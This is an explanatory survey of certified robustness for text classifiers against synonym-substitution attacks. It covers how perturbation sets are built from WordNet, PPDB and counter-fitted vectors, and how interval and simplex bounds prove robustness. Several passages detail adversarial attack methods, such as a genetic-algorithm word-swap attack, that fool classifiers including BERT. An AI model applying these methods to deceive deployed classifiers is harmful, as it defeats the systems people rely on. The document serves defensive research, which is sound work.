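# Synonym lists and learned paraphrase sets in certified robustness for text classifiers

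## What a certificate against rewording promises

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a small change of wording can change the label they assign even when a human reader sees no difference. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". The paper's classifier labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

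Certified robustness is an attempt to rule out such failures by proof. Someone first specifies which changes of wording count, and an algorithm then proves that none of them alters the classifier's answer. The specification can be a set of written lists of allowed word swaps, which is the simpler case, or it can include whatever a trained paraphrase generator can produce.

The one-line review "A funny film, and I highly recommend it" should be labelled "favourable". If x is this sentence, f(x) is the label the classifier gives it. The perturbation set S(x), also known as the threat model, is the set of altered inputs for which that label must stay the same. With synonym lists, each word has its own allowed replacements, including itself, and S(x) contains every sentence formed by choosing one for each position. If the only other words allowed are "amusing" or "comical" for "funny", "movie"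 for "film", and "commend" for "recommend", S(x) contains 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sentences, including "A comical movie, and I highly commend it". Each further word with synonyms multiplies the count. For the full-length film reviews in the IMDB collection, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10^31 variants per review and a maximum of 10^271, so no computer can try them all.

A classifier is robust at x if it gives the right label to every member of S(x), and its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs where this holds. For long texts, nobody can measure robust accuracy exactly, but researchers can find upper and lower bounds. An attack searches S(x) for a sentence that the classifier mislabels. The share of inputs for which the attack finds no such sentence is an upper bound, since a better search might find more errors. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the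 classifier labels correctly with a certificate. Interval bound propagation, for example, computes a range guaranteed to contain the classifier's output for every sentence in S(x). If every value in that range gives the right label, the classifier is certified as robust at x. The range usually also contains values that no sentence in S(x) produces, so a classifier can be robust at x without being certified. Some certificates are statistical and have a small, stated chance of error.

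*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) still builds S(x) by letting each word change to one of its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, and requires the same label for every text in S(x). *CluCERT* (2025), a work on certifying large language models, uses a looser definition that counts changed words and ignores what they change into. It defines a certified radius d such that the answer stays the same under any change to at most d words. Taken literally, this definition puts "A funny film, and I hardly recommend it" within a radius of 1 of the example, so a certificate at that radius would prove that the classifier calls this review favourable too.

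### Two ways a set can fail

The algorithm takes the set S(x) as given and the proof does not check it, so a proof can be flawless even if the set is badly chosen.

A set can omit rewordings that people use, and the certificate, though still true, doesn't cover them. Someone who liked the film might have written "Go and see it, it's hilarious", but no set of one-for-one word swaps contains that sentence. Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions of words to future work, and they describe robustness to swaps as necessary but not sufficient for a model that truly understands language. Many certified defences also assume that the defender has the attacker's synonym lists, which Bouri and colleagues call often unrealistic. An attacker with a different thesaurus can use substitutions outside the set.

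A set can also contain edits that change the meaning. Such an edit makes the score on an ordinary test a little noisier, but if it is in S(x), the certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer to two texts that may deserve different ones. Researchers first worked this out for images. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) treats insensitivity to meaningful changes as a failure, alongside the more familiar oversensitivity to meaningless ones. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey of language models, likewise concludes that a robust model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct label.

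The clearest measurement comes from images of handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used a classifier with a certificate for 87% of test images. For those images, the classifier's answer provably stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit, trying to make people see a different digit. People saw a different digit in 88% of the images altered by hand, and the classifier's answer matched the human label for only 12% of that batch, no better than chance. An automated version of the attack was weaker, with 60% of answers still matching. The certificate was correct throughout, because it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its old answer even when the image had become a different digit.

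A better measure of closeness would help only to a limited extent. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if, for every input, all inputs with the same label lie nearer than any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Under any other distance, some input has a variant with the same label that lies farther away than a variant with a different label, so any radius that includes the first also includes the second. This result applies to sets defined by a distance and a radius. Word lists made by applying a distance threshold in a vector space start with the same problem, but a person can partly correct it by removing bad entries.

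The evidence for text is less direct. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used SAFER, a certified training method that randomly swaps words for listed synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11% for BERT and from 31% to 10% for RoBERTa. They also tested the opposite attack, replacing a single word with its antonym so that the correct answer should change. This attack succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same, and its success rate rose from 57% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa.

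These increases are moderate, and even with ordinary training, the models' predictions already didn't change for more than half of the antonym swaps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of those swaps also leave the correct answer unchanged. Still, the increases are consistent with the digit experiment. A2T, an adversarial training method without a certificate, protected less against synonyms and left the antonym rate within about a point of its starting value. Training against both attacks cut the antonym rate to between 33% and 39%, but synonym attacks then succeeded 26% to 28% of the time, well above the SAFER figures.

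### Where the word lists come from

Most lists go back to some combination of three resources: a dictionary-like database, a collection of paraphrases mined from translations, and word vectors.

WordNet, begun at Princeton in 1985, is the one compiled by hand. It groups English words into synonym sets, each standing for one sense, so a word with several senses appears in several sets. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, counts two words as synonyms if they share at least one sense. He also notes that the database cannot determine which sense a word has in a given sentence. A program that collects all of a word's WordNet synonyms therefore mixes the senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate this with the review "I highly recommend it". In the sense of expressing a good opinion, "recommend" shares a set with "commend". In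 the sense of pushing for something, it shares one with "urge" and "advocate", neither of which fits the review.

The problem is worse for "funny", which WordNet groups with "amusing", "comic" and "mirthful" in one sense, "odd" and "peculiar" in another, and "shady" and "suspicious" in a third. Merging the senses yields 17 alternatives, 11 of them from the wrong sense. Even the right sense includes "laughable", and a laughable film is usually a bad one. WordNet also has gaps, since only about 40% of its words had any synonym when Miller described it.

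The Paraphrase Database, or PPDB, is much larger and much rougher. Ganitkevitch, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2013) extracted it from over 100 million pairs of translated sentences, assuming that two English phrases with the same foreign translation probably mean the same thing. "Thrown into jail" and "imprisoned" both line up with the German "festgenommen", so they become a pair. The English part has over 220 million entries, about 8 million of them for single words. The method also produces wrong pairs when the software misaligns a translation. The original ranking listed "embayments" as the top paraphrase for "berries".

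*PPDB 2.0* (Pavlick, Rastogi and colleagues) re-ranked the collection with a model fitted to human ratings of 26,455 pairs. This raised the correlation with human judgement from 0.41 to 0.71 and moved "strawberries" to the top of that list, although not all berries are strawberries. *Adding Semantics to Data-Driven Paraphrasing* (Pavlick, Bos and colleagues) shows that PPDB pairs stand in a variety of relations. In some pairs, one phrase implies the other but not the reverse ("little girl" and "girl"), and in others the two exclude each other ("nobody" and "someone"). The second version of PPDB uses a trained model to label each pair with its relation.

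Word vectors are lists of numbers, one list per word, that a program learns from large amounts of text. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar vectors, which captures a good deal of meaning but can also give opposites similar vectors. In GloVe, a widely used collection of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Chen and colleagues drew their synonym lists from GloVe, so some of the insensitivity they measured in the antonym experiment may come from opposites in those lists.

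Counter-fitting, described in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016), addresses this defect by adjusting finished vectors to reduce a cost with three parts. The distance between two vectors is d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The adjusted versions of u and w are written u′ and w′.

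- For each pair of antonyms the cost is max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)), which pushes the two apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms it is d(u′, w′), which pulls them together.
- For each pair of words that began within a distance of 0.2, it is max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)), which discourages old neighbours from drifting apart and so preserves what the original vectors had captured.

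The three parts are weighted equally, and the adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop. The synonym pairs come from the largest version of PPDB 2.0, which has the highest recall and the lowest average precision. The antonym pairs come from both PPDB 2.0 and WordNet, whose synonyms are not used. After the adjustment, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", the last of which is not a synonym. The neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC".

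The synonym lists are therefore only partly hand-specified. Gradient descent produced the vectors, and a trained model labelled many of the pairs behind them. There are only 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, fewer than one per word on average, so most entries in a list of eight or ten neighbours must come from the geometry of the vector space rather than from a listed pair. This can be useful. Mrkšić and colleagues report that, of eight badly misjudged word pairs that counter-fitting corrected, five appeared in neither set of constraints. But nobody can trace a given neighbour back to a decision that a person made.

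However much training went into them, these lists are finite, readable by a person, and fixed before certification begins. A learned set has no such list and is defined by what a trained generator can produce from the input.

### Four points of comparison

Tractability is whether an algorithm can complete the proof, how much computation it needs, and which classifiers it works for. The proof requires a computation over S(x), because a useful certificate has to allow swaps from the original word only. Giving all listed synonyms the same vector would avoid this computation by making them indistinguishable to the classifier, but it would also merge words linked through chains of neighbours. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of 50,000 words would collapse into a single class containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

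A set is auditable if a person can inspect it and see what the certificate covers. With the same vocabulary and at most eight neighbours per word, there are at most about 205,000 entries to read, since 24,389 of the words have no neighbours. Reading them all would be tedious but possible, unlike reading 10^31 sentences. But an entry can look fine in the list and still be wrong in a sentence, as when "odd" replaces "funny".

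Coverage is the share of real, meaning-preserving rewordings that fall inside S(x). Nobody can list every way of saying that a film is funny and worth seeing, so any coverage figure has to come from a sample, and the figure depends on whose rewordings the sample includes.

The last point is how much of S(x) a careful reader would reject because it no longer means the same as x or no longer deserves the same label. A sentence can change its meaning and keep its label. "An odd film, and I highly recommend it" says something new but is still favourable, which matters little for sentiment classification and a great deal for sorting films by genre. Errors also accumulate across a sentence. If nine in ten entries on every list fit their context, and someone swaps ten words independently at random, only about 35% of the resulting sentences will have no bad substitutions (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), but the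 certificate covers the other 65% as well.

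## Neighbour lists from counter-fitted vectors, certified with intervals

Jia and colleagues took their word lists from the attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). The attack replaces words in a text until the classifier's output changes, while trying to keep each replacement close enough in meaning that a human reader would still classify the text the same way.

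### From an attack's rules to a fixed set

The attack's basic step is to replace one word. It picks a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions, and finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in a space of counter-fitted vectors. It discards any that lie more than 0.5 away. A language model ranks the remaining candidates by how probable they are in context, and the attack keeps the top four. It then inserts whichever of the four most increases the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. A genetic algorithm applies this step to a population of 60 altered texts, recombines the most successful ones and repeats for up to 20 generations. An attempt on a film review counts as a failure if it changes more than 20% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues fooled their sentiment classifier on 97% of the reviews they tried, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When volunteers labelled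 altered reviews, 92.3% of their labels matched the original.

The neighbour and language-model rules apply to the current text at each step, not to the original. Once "funny" has become "amusing", the next candidates are the neighbours of "amusing", and the new word also affects how the language model scores replacements beside it. A sentence therefore belongs to the perturbation set if some sequence of permitted steps leads to it. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published attacks, keeps this behaviour in its version of the attack, where only the 20% limit compares the altered text with the original.

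Jia and colleagues found chains of neighbours that run through more than a third of the vocabulary, and 79% of the remaining words have no neighbours. An attack that may replace the same word repeatedly could in principle follow such a chain from "good" to "bad", with every step looking reasonable.

Jia and colleagues changed the rules in three ways. First, they defined the allowed swaps relative to the original sentence and let each position change only once, which rules out chains of swaps. Second, they used a faster language model that reads six words on either side of the swap instead of one. A neighbour passes if it lowers the log-probability of this window by no more than 5. This is lenient, because if the logarithms are natural, the altered text may be about 150 times less probable than the original. Third, they applied this filter only at test time. They trained the classifier to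 be robust to every neighbour on the unfiltered lists, so that it would not become specialised to one language model's scores.

They also dropped the limit on the number of changed words, so every word that has a list can change at once. The new set is therefore not simply a smaller version of the old one, even though it excludes chains. The filter checks each swap only in an otherwise unaltered text, never in combination with other swaps. It also lets through some plain errors. In one of the paper's sample attacks, a reviewer's mistyped phrase "how the did it" became "how the am it".

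The simplification gives each position its own list, which stays the same regardless of changes at other positions. Interval bound propagation depends on this independence.

### Bounds from the words to the label

Interval bound propagation (IBP) came from work on images, where each pixel varies within a range. A list of words has no such range, so the first step is to build one from the word vectors that the classifier takes as input. These are separate from the counter-fitted vectors, which are used only to make the lists.

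Suppose the review is "good film", and the lists allow "fine" and "great" for "good", and "movie" for "film". A toy classifier represents each word by two numbers, averages the two words' vectors to get (a, b), and calls the review favourable if the score 2a − b − 0.2 is above zero. There are only six sentences, so it is easy to compute every score:

| | film (0.1, 0.4) | movie (0.2, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
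| good (1.0, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| fine (0.8, 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| great (1.2, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The lowest score is 0.35, for "fine film", so the classifier is robust on this review. IBP reaches the same verdict without going through the sentences:

1. For each position, it finds the smallest box that contains all the listed vectors. For the first word, the first coordinate runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the second from 0.2 to 0.6. For the second word, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4.
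2. It averages the lower ends and the upper ends, so a lies between 0.45 and 0.70, and b between 0.25 and 0.50.
3. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.45 − 0.50 − 0.2 = 0.20.

This bound is above zero, so IBP certifies the review. The bound is 0.15 below the true worst case, and the whole gap comes from the first word's box. The worst corner of that box, (0.8, 0.6), combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great", and no word on the list has that vector. The worst corner of the second box, (0.1, 0.4), is the vector for "film". Although the bound is loose, the work of computing it grows with the total length of the lists rather than with the number of possible sentences.

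If "terrible", with the vector (0.1, 1.2), is added to the first list, the first box expands to include it, the bound falls to −0.8, and IBP no longer certifies the review. This time the bound is exact, since −0.8 is the score of "terrible film". The classifier is right to call that phrase unfavourable, so the error is in the list. Training the classifier until IBP certifies the review again would make it call "terrible film" favourable.

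Real networks have many layers, and IBP needs a rule for each kind of operation in them. An affine layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If the input intervals have centres m and half-widths r, an output with weights w and constant c has centre w·m + c and half-width |w|·r, where |w| is w with its minus signs removed. In the first version of the example, a and b have centres 0.575 and 0.375, both with half-width 0.125. The score therefore has centre 0.575 and half-width 2 × 0.125 + 1 × 0.125 = 0.375, so it lies between 0.20 and 0.95. For functions that never decrease, such as the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of the interval.

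These two rules came from earlier work on images, and Jia and colleagues added two more for networks that read text. One covers multiplication, which is needed for an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. The smallest and largest possible products of two factors always occur at the ends of their intervals, so it is enough to multiply the four pairs of endpoints. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8.

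The other addition is for softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Attention layers use these weights to decide how much each word counts. A word's weight is largest when its own score is at the upper end of its interval and all other scores are at their lower ends:

largest weight of word c = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)), summed over all other words j,

where u and l are the upper and lower ends. The smallest weight follows by exchanging the two. With two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Taken singly, these limits are exact, but the intervals no longer record that the two weights sum to 1. If both words carry the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, yet multiplying and adding the intervals gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46.

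### Training a network to fit its bounds

Applied to an ordinary network, such bounds prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to have tight ones. For each training example, f is the usual loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and u is IBP's upper bound on that loss over all allowed rewordings. Training minimises

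(1 − κ) · f + κ · u,

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. It was 0.8 for film reviews. Since u comes from the same kinds of arithmetic as f, gradient descent can reduce it in the same way.

Training starts with the boxes shrunk to a point and enlarges them gradually. With full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy on development data fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short runs of words, and from 68.8% to 46.6% for a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order.

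The other is a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before IBP draws the box. In the toy example, if the layer replaces each vector (a, b) with the single number a − b/2, the first list becomes 0.9, 0.65 and 0.9, and the second becomes −0.1 and 0.05. The score is now the sum of the two words' numbers minus 0.2. Its lower bound is 0.65 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.35, which is the true worst case because every corner of the box now has a word in it. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, no CNN that Jia and colleagues trained got above 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

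### What the certificates covered

Jia and colleagues tested two tasks. On IMDB, the classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. On SNLI, it labels pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and only the second sentence may change. They compared IBP training with standard training and with data augmentation, which added four randomly reworded copies of each training example. They attacked the classifiers with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, restricted to the new set.

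| Task and classifier | Training | Correct under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | Standard | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| IMDB, CNN | Augmentation | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IMDB, CNN | IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, bag of words | IBP | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, LSTM | IBP | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Standard | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| SNLI, bag of words | Augmentation | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| SNLI, bag of words | IBP | 75.0 | 72.7 |
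| SNLI, attention | Standard | 40.3 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, attention | Augmentation | 70.8 | 1.4 |
| SNLI, attention | IBP | 73.7 | 72.4 |

For the best IMDB model, the robust accuracy on the 1,000 test reviews lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range given that the median review has 10^31 variants. Computing the certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours and gave no guarantee about the variants it did not try. During training, each pass over the data takes two to four times as long as usual.

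The SNLI attention model with augmented training withstood the attack on 70.8% of the test pairs, nearly as often as the IBP-trained model, but IBP could certify only 1.4%. The model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 1.4% and 70.8%. Augmentation does better here than on IMDB, probably because the sentences are short, about nine words on average, and have far fewer variants.

IBP training lowers accuracy on unaltered text. On IMDB, the CNN's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, and on SNLI, the bag-of-words model's fell from 83% to 79%. About 8 of the roughly 15 points between the ordinary CNN's 89% and the certified 74.2% are therefore additional mistakes on unaltered reviews. The IBP-trained CNN labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the ordinary CNN did on new reviews, and making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest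 that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

In 92% of successful attacks on the ordinary CNN, the network had been more than 70% confident in its original answer, compared with 14% for the IBP-trained CNN. Errors that required many simultaneous swaps also almost disappeared with IBP training, and the attack either succeeded with a couple of swaps or failed.

Words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary have no neighbours and so can never change, which means a classifier could be certified as robust by relying on them. Jia and colleagues considered this cheating and deleted all such words from the reviews. But nearly half of the 50,000 words they kept have no neighbours either, so training rewards reliance on those too. A network trained this way may be robust partly because it relies on words with no listed neighbours, even though someone with a better thesaurus could replace them.

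### Smaller boxes and bounds on slopes

Later work kept the lists and tried to improve the bounds. Jia and colleagues had kept the GloVe vectors fixed and trained only the layer on top of them. In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) retrained the vectors themselves with a two-part loss. The first part takes the largest gap in each coordinate between a word and any of its listed synonyms and sums these gaps, so reducing it narrows the box. The second part pushes the word away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart, because otherwise the whole vocabulary would collapse together.

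Combined with IBP training, this raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. The IMDB baseline of 76.73% was already well above the 67.83% that Wang and colleagues list for the original CNN. They had used a larger CNN and tuned its training, which evidently helped about as much as the new vectors.

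Narrowing the boxes as far as possible would give all synonyms the same vector and so merge "good" with "bad". The second part of the loss works against this, but it acts on random words. If a word's list wrongly includes an antonym, training pulls it closer as if it were a synonym.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, replaced intervals with bounds on slopes. Their method computes a bound M_ij on the slope of each output i with respect to each input coordinate j. If the input shifts by δ, output i changes by at most Σ M_ij |δ_j|. Training adds the sum of all M_ij to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive overall. For a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB, one pass over the data took 25 seconds, compared with 4 minutes and 53 seconds for IBP. S-GBT, a newer method by Bouri and colleagues, also bounds curvature, which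 is how fast the slopes can change. They derived it only for LSTMs and CNNs.

Both papers report accuracy under attack, though they call it certified robust accuracy. The 2025 paper's 84.3% on IMDB was measured against one search algorithm, so it is not comparable with the certified 74.2% of Jia and colleagues. The inequalities could in principle yield certificates, but the reported figures don't show how many inputs they would certify.

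The headline figure for S-GBT needs a further correction. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% under attack on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. But they count only questions that the classifier got right before the attack, which for S-GBT was 63.3% of them. As a share of all questions, S-GBT's figure is about 57%. They took the 67.3% unchanged from the 2025 paper, whose definition has no such restriction. If that definition is accurate, S-GBT did worse than the 2025 method on this measure.

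### Why depth defeats intervals

The largest networks in these experiments are small by current standards because the errors of IBP compound from layer to layer. A layer that only rotates a two-dimensional vector by 45 degrees leaves all distances unchanged, so it cannot make a set of vectors any larger. But the affine rule adds the absolute values of the two weights in each row, both about 0.71, so every interval becomes about 1.41 times as wide. After eight such layers, every vector is back where it started, but the intervals are 16 times as wide, and after 24 layers they are 4,096 times as wide.

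The intervals widen because they record the range of each quantity but not the relations between quantities. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the methods it compares in this family, with bounds that often become vacuous on deep networks. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) found the bounds very loose for any text classifier not trained to fit them, possibly because substitutes lie far apart in vector space.

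Training can compensate for much of this. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Such training can even work for a transformer, the attention-based architecture behind current language models. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), however, a transformer trained normally on SST-2 classified 82.0% of sentences correctly, and IBP verified 0.6%. Linear bounds did better, verifying 65.0% of sentences against one swap and 38.7% against up to six. They enclose each quantity between two linear functions of the input instead of two constants, so they preserve some of the relations that intervals lose.

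After certified training, IBP alone verified 76.6% and a combination of the two methods verified 77.4%, with accuracy on unaltered sentences at about 78%. The IBP figure is the same for one permitted swap as for six, because each word's box contains all its synonyms and the boxes cannot encode a limit on how many words change together.

Depth remains an obstacle, although attention by itself is not. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) built an IBP version of BERT, whose standard form has 12 layers. They report its certified accuracy as "N.A." because the bounds were too loose to use. In their tests, the original IBP method with a shallow CNN certified 68.60% on IMDB, compared with 74.2% in the original paper. They used no language-model filter, which makes the set of substitutions larger and probably explains part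 of the difference. Their own system certified 76.45%. It uses IBP only for a shallow network at the input and handles BERT by smoothing, which means voting over randomly altered copies.

Research in 2026 has concentrated on tighter bounds for transformers. Some of it replaces the word lists with a simpler region. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) checks all inputs within a distance ε of each word's vector, and suggests that this can relieve concern about any synonym substitution inside the region. This is correct, but synonyms whose vectors lie farther away get no protection, and ε alone doesn't show which words are covered. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead gives each word a region with a more flexible shape than a ball or a box. It tests these regions in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a much smaller version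 of BERT, using sets of five paraphrases. The flexible regions revealed differences between attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, that certificates over balls could not.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, bound the whole attention-weighted sum instead of bounding each attention weight separately. They prove that the sum reaches its extreme value when every score is at one end of its interval. Once the words are sorted by the values they carry, the number of combinations to try is only about the number of words. In the earlier example of two words that both carry the value 1, this gives exactly 1 instead of a range from 0.54 to 1.46. They also prove that no method can give tighter bounds if the intervals are all that is known about the scores. Their tests were on image classifiers.

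The most recent analysis, Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), places the main difficulty outside softmax. Ataei studies a single attention head, which computes scores by multiplying a vector for the attending word, the query, with a vector for each word it attends to, a key. When the query and keys can all vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with only two words, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Ataei also proves that any method that bounds one operation at a time, as IBP and linear bounds do, adds up a separate worst case for each operation, even though no single input could produce them all. His alternative bounds the operations together. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, it gave tighter bounds than two standard linear methods, typically by a factor of four to twenty.

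Ataei's result is more encouraging for written word lists, because the exact worst case of a single head can be computed efficiently. If s_j is the score of word j and h_j the value it carries, the head's output is Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j). This exceeds a threshold t exactly when Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − t) > 0. Once the query word is fixed, each term depends only on the word chosen at one position, so an algorithm can pick the worst word at each position separately and repeat this for every word on the query's list. A single head is therefore harder to analyse exactly over the box than over the list it replaced. This advantage of lists does not extend to the next layer, where the vector at each position depends on the swaps at all the others and can take as many values as there are sentences in the perturbation set.

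## Synonym pairs with a limit on the number of swaps

Jia and colleagues let every listed word change at once. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, published the same year, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead limit the number of words that may change to δ. The review "A funny film, and I highly recommend it" had 12 variants in the earlier example, counting the original. A limit of one swap allows 5 of them, a limit of two allows 10, and a limit of three allows all 12.

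Huang and colleagues took synonym pairs from PPDB and filtered them with the language-processing library spaCy by fine-grained part of speech, which distinguishes "gives" from "gave" as well as verbs from nouns. The resulting sets of variants are small. Each of the 1,821 test sentences in SST, a collection of film-review sentences, has at most 49 variants for δ = 1, 674 for δ = 2 and 5,136 for δ = 3.

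Limiting the number of swaps also limits how far errors in the lists can accumulate. If nine in ten entries fit their context, a sentence has a 73% chance of containing no bad substitutions after three random swaps, compared with 35% after ten. However, the limit reduces coverage, since a set with δ = 3 excludes any text in which a writer has changed four words.

### From a box to a simplex

The boxes of the previous section cannot express a limit on the number of swaps. Suppose a classifier scores a review by adding up a contribution from each word, and calls the review favourable if the score is above zero. One review scores 0.60, and six of its words have one synonym each. One of these synonyms would lower the score by 0.20 and the other five by 0.10 each. If at most two words can be swapped, the lowest possible score is 0.60 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the classifier is robust on this review.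 The boxes allow all six swaps together, which would lower the score to 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, so they cannot be used to certify the prediction.

Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex, the general form of a triangle. Joining a sentence's word vectors end to end makes each variant of the sentence one point in a large space. For a two-word sentence with one number per word, the original might be at (0, 0), the two single swaps at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the double swap at (1, 1). The box is the square with these four corners. With a budget of one swap, the simplex is the triangle formed by the original and the two single swaps, which excludes (1, 1).

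For larger budgets, there are too many variants to build a shape around all of them, so the method stretches the simplex of single swaps. If x is the original and p is a sentence with one swap, the corner at p moves to

x + δ · (p − x),

which is δ times as far from x. With δ = 2, the triangle's corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the double swap (1, 1) lies halfway between the last two. In general, a variant with k swaps, where k is at most δ, is a weighted average of the corners. Each of its swaps has weight 1/δ, and the original has the remaining 1 − k/δ. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, prove that a stretched shape of this kind contains every allowed variant, and they extend it to other edits that preserve the length of the text.

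Stretching also adds points that no sentence produces. The corner (2, 0) stands for a first word that has moved twice as far as its synonym. In the six-word example, the lowest score over the simplex is at the corner for the most damaging swap, so the bound is 0.60 − δ × 0.20:

| Budget δ | True lowest score | Simplex bound | Bound with all six words free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
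| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The simplex bound yields a certificate when the limit is one or two swaps. When the limit is four, it is looser than the bound with no limit, because it counts the worst swap four times.

### What the first layer does to the budget

The word classifier in these experiments is a small convolutional network. Its first layer has 100 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum over a window of five neighbouring words and applies a ReLU. The network then averages the results and passes them to a final linear layer. A weighted sum over a simplex reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, and a ReLU preserves this because it never decreases. The method therefore only needs to run the corners, at most 49 points, through the first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each unit. After that, it uses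 ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP).

This shortcut works only if the first layer is affine, apart from a ReLU or similar function after it, and the word vectors don't depend on the surrounding words. It therefore doesn't apply to LSTMs or to models that read contextual vectors.

The bounds only partly enforce the limit on swaps after the first layer. Each unit's interval reflects the worst swap in its own window, multiplied by δ. The averaging step then adds up the worst cases of all the windows, including windows that share no words. The final bound can therefore include a different swap in each part of the sentence, even with a budget of one.

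Within a window, the simplex's advantage over an unlimited set also shrinks as δ grows. In a five-word window, the combined effect of changing every word is at most five times the largest single effect, so from δ = 5 the simplex can't give tighter first-layer bounds than letting every word take its worst synonym. In many transformers, the first layer handles each word separately, so the window is effectively one word. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* points out that the simplex is then looser than an unlimited set for any budget above one.

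That paper's own method keeps count of the swaps. It first bounds the network's output by a linear function of the word vectors and then goes through the sentence word by word. For each number of swaps used so far, it stores the lowest total that the words up to that point can produce. If g(i, j) is the lowest total after i words and j swaps, then

g(i, j) = min( g(i − 1, j) + original word i, g(i − 1, j − 1) + worst synonym of word i ),

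where each word stands for its contribution to the linear function. In the six-word example, this gives the true lowest score for every budget. In a real network, the linear function is itself only a bound, so some looseness remains, but the budget adds none.

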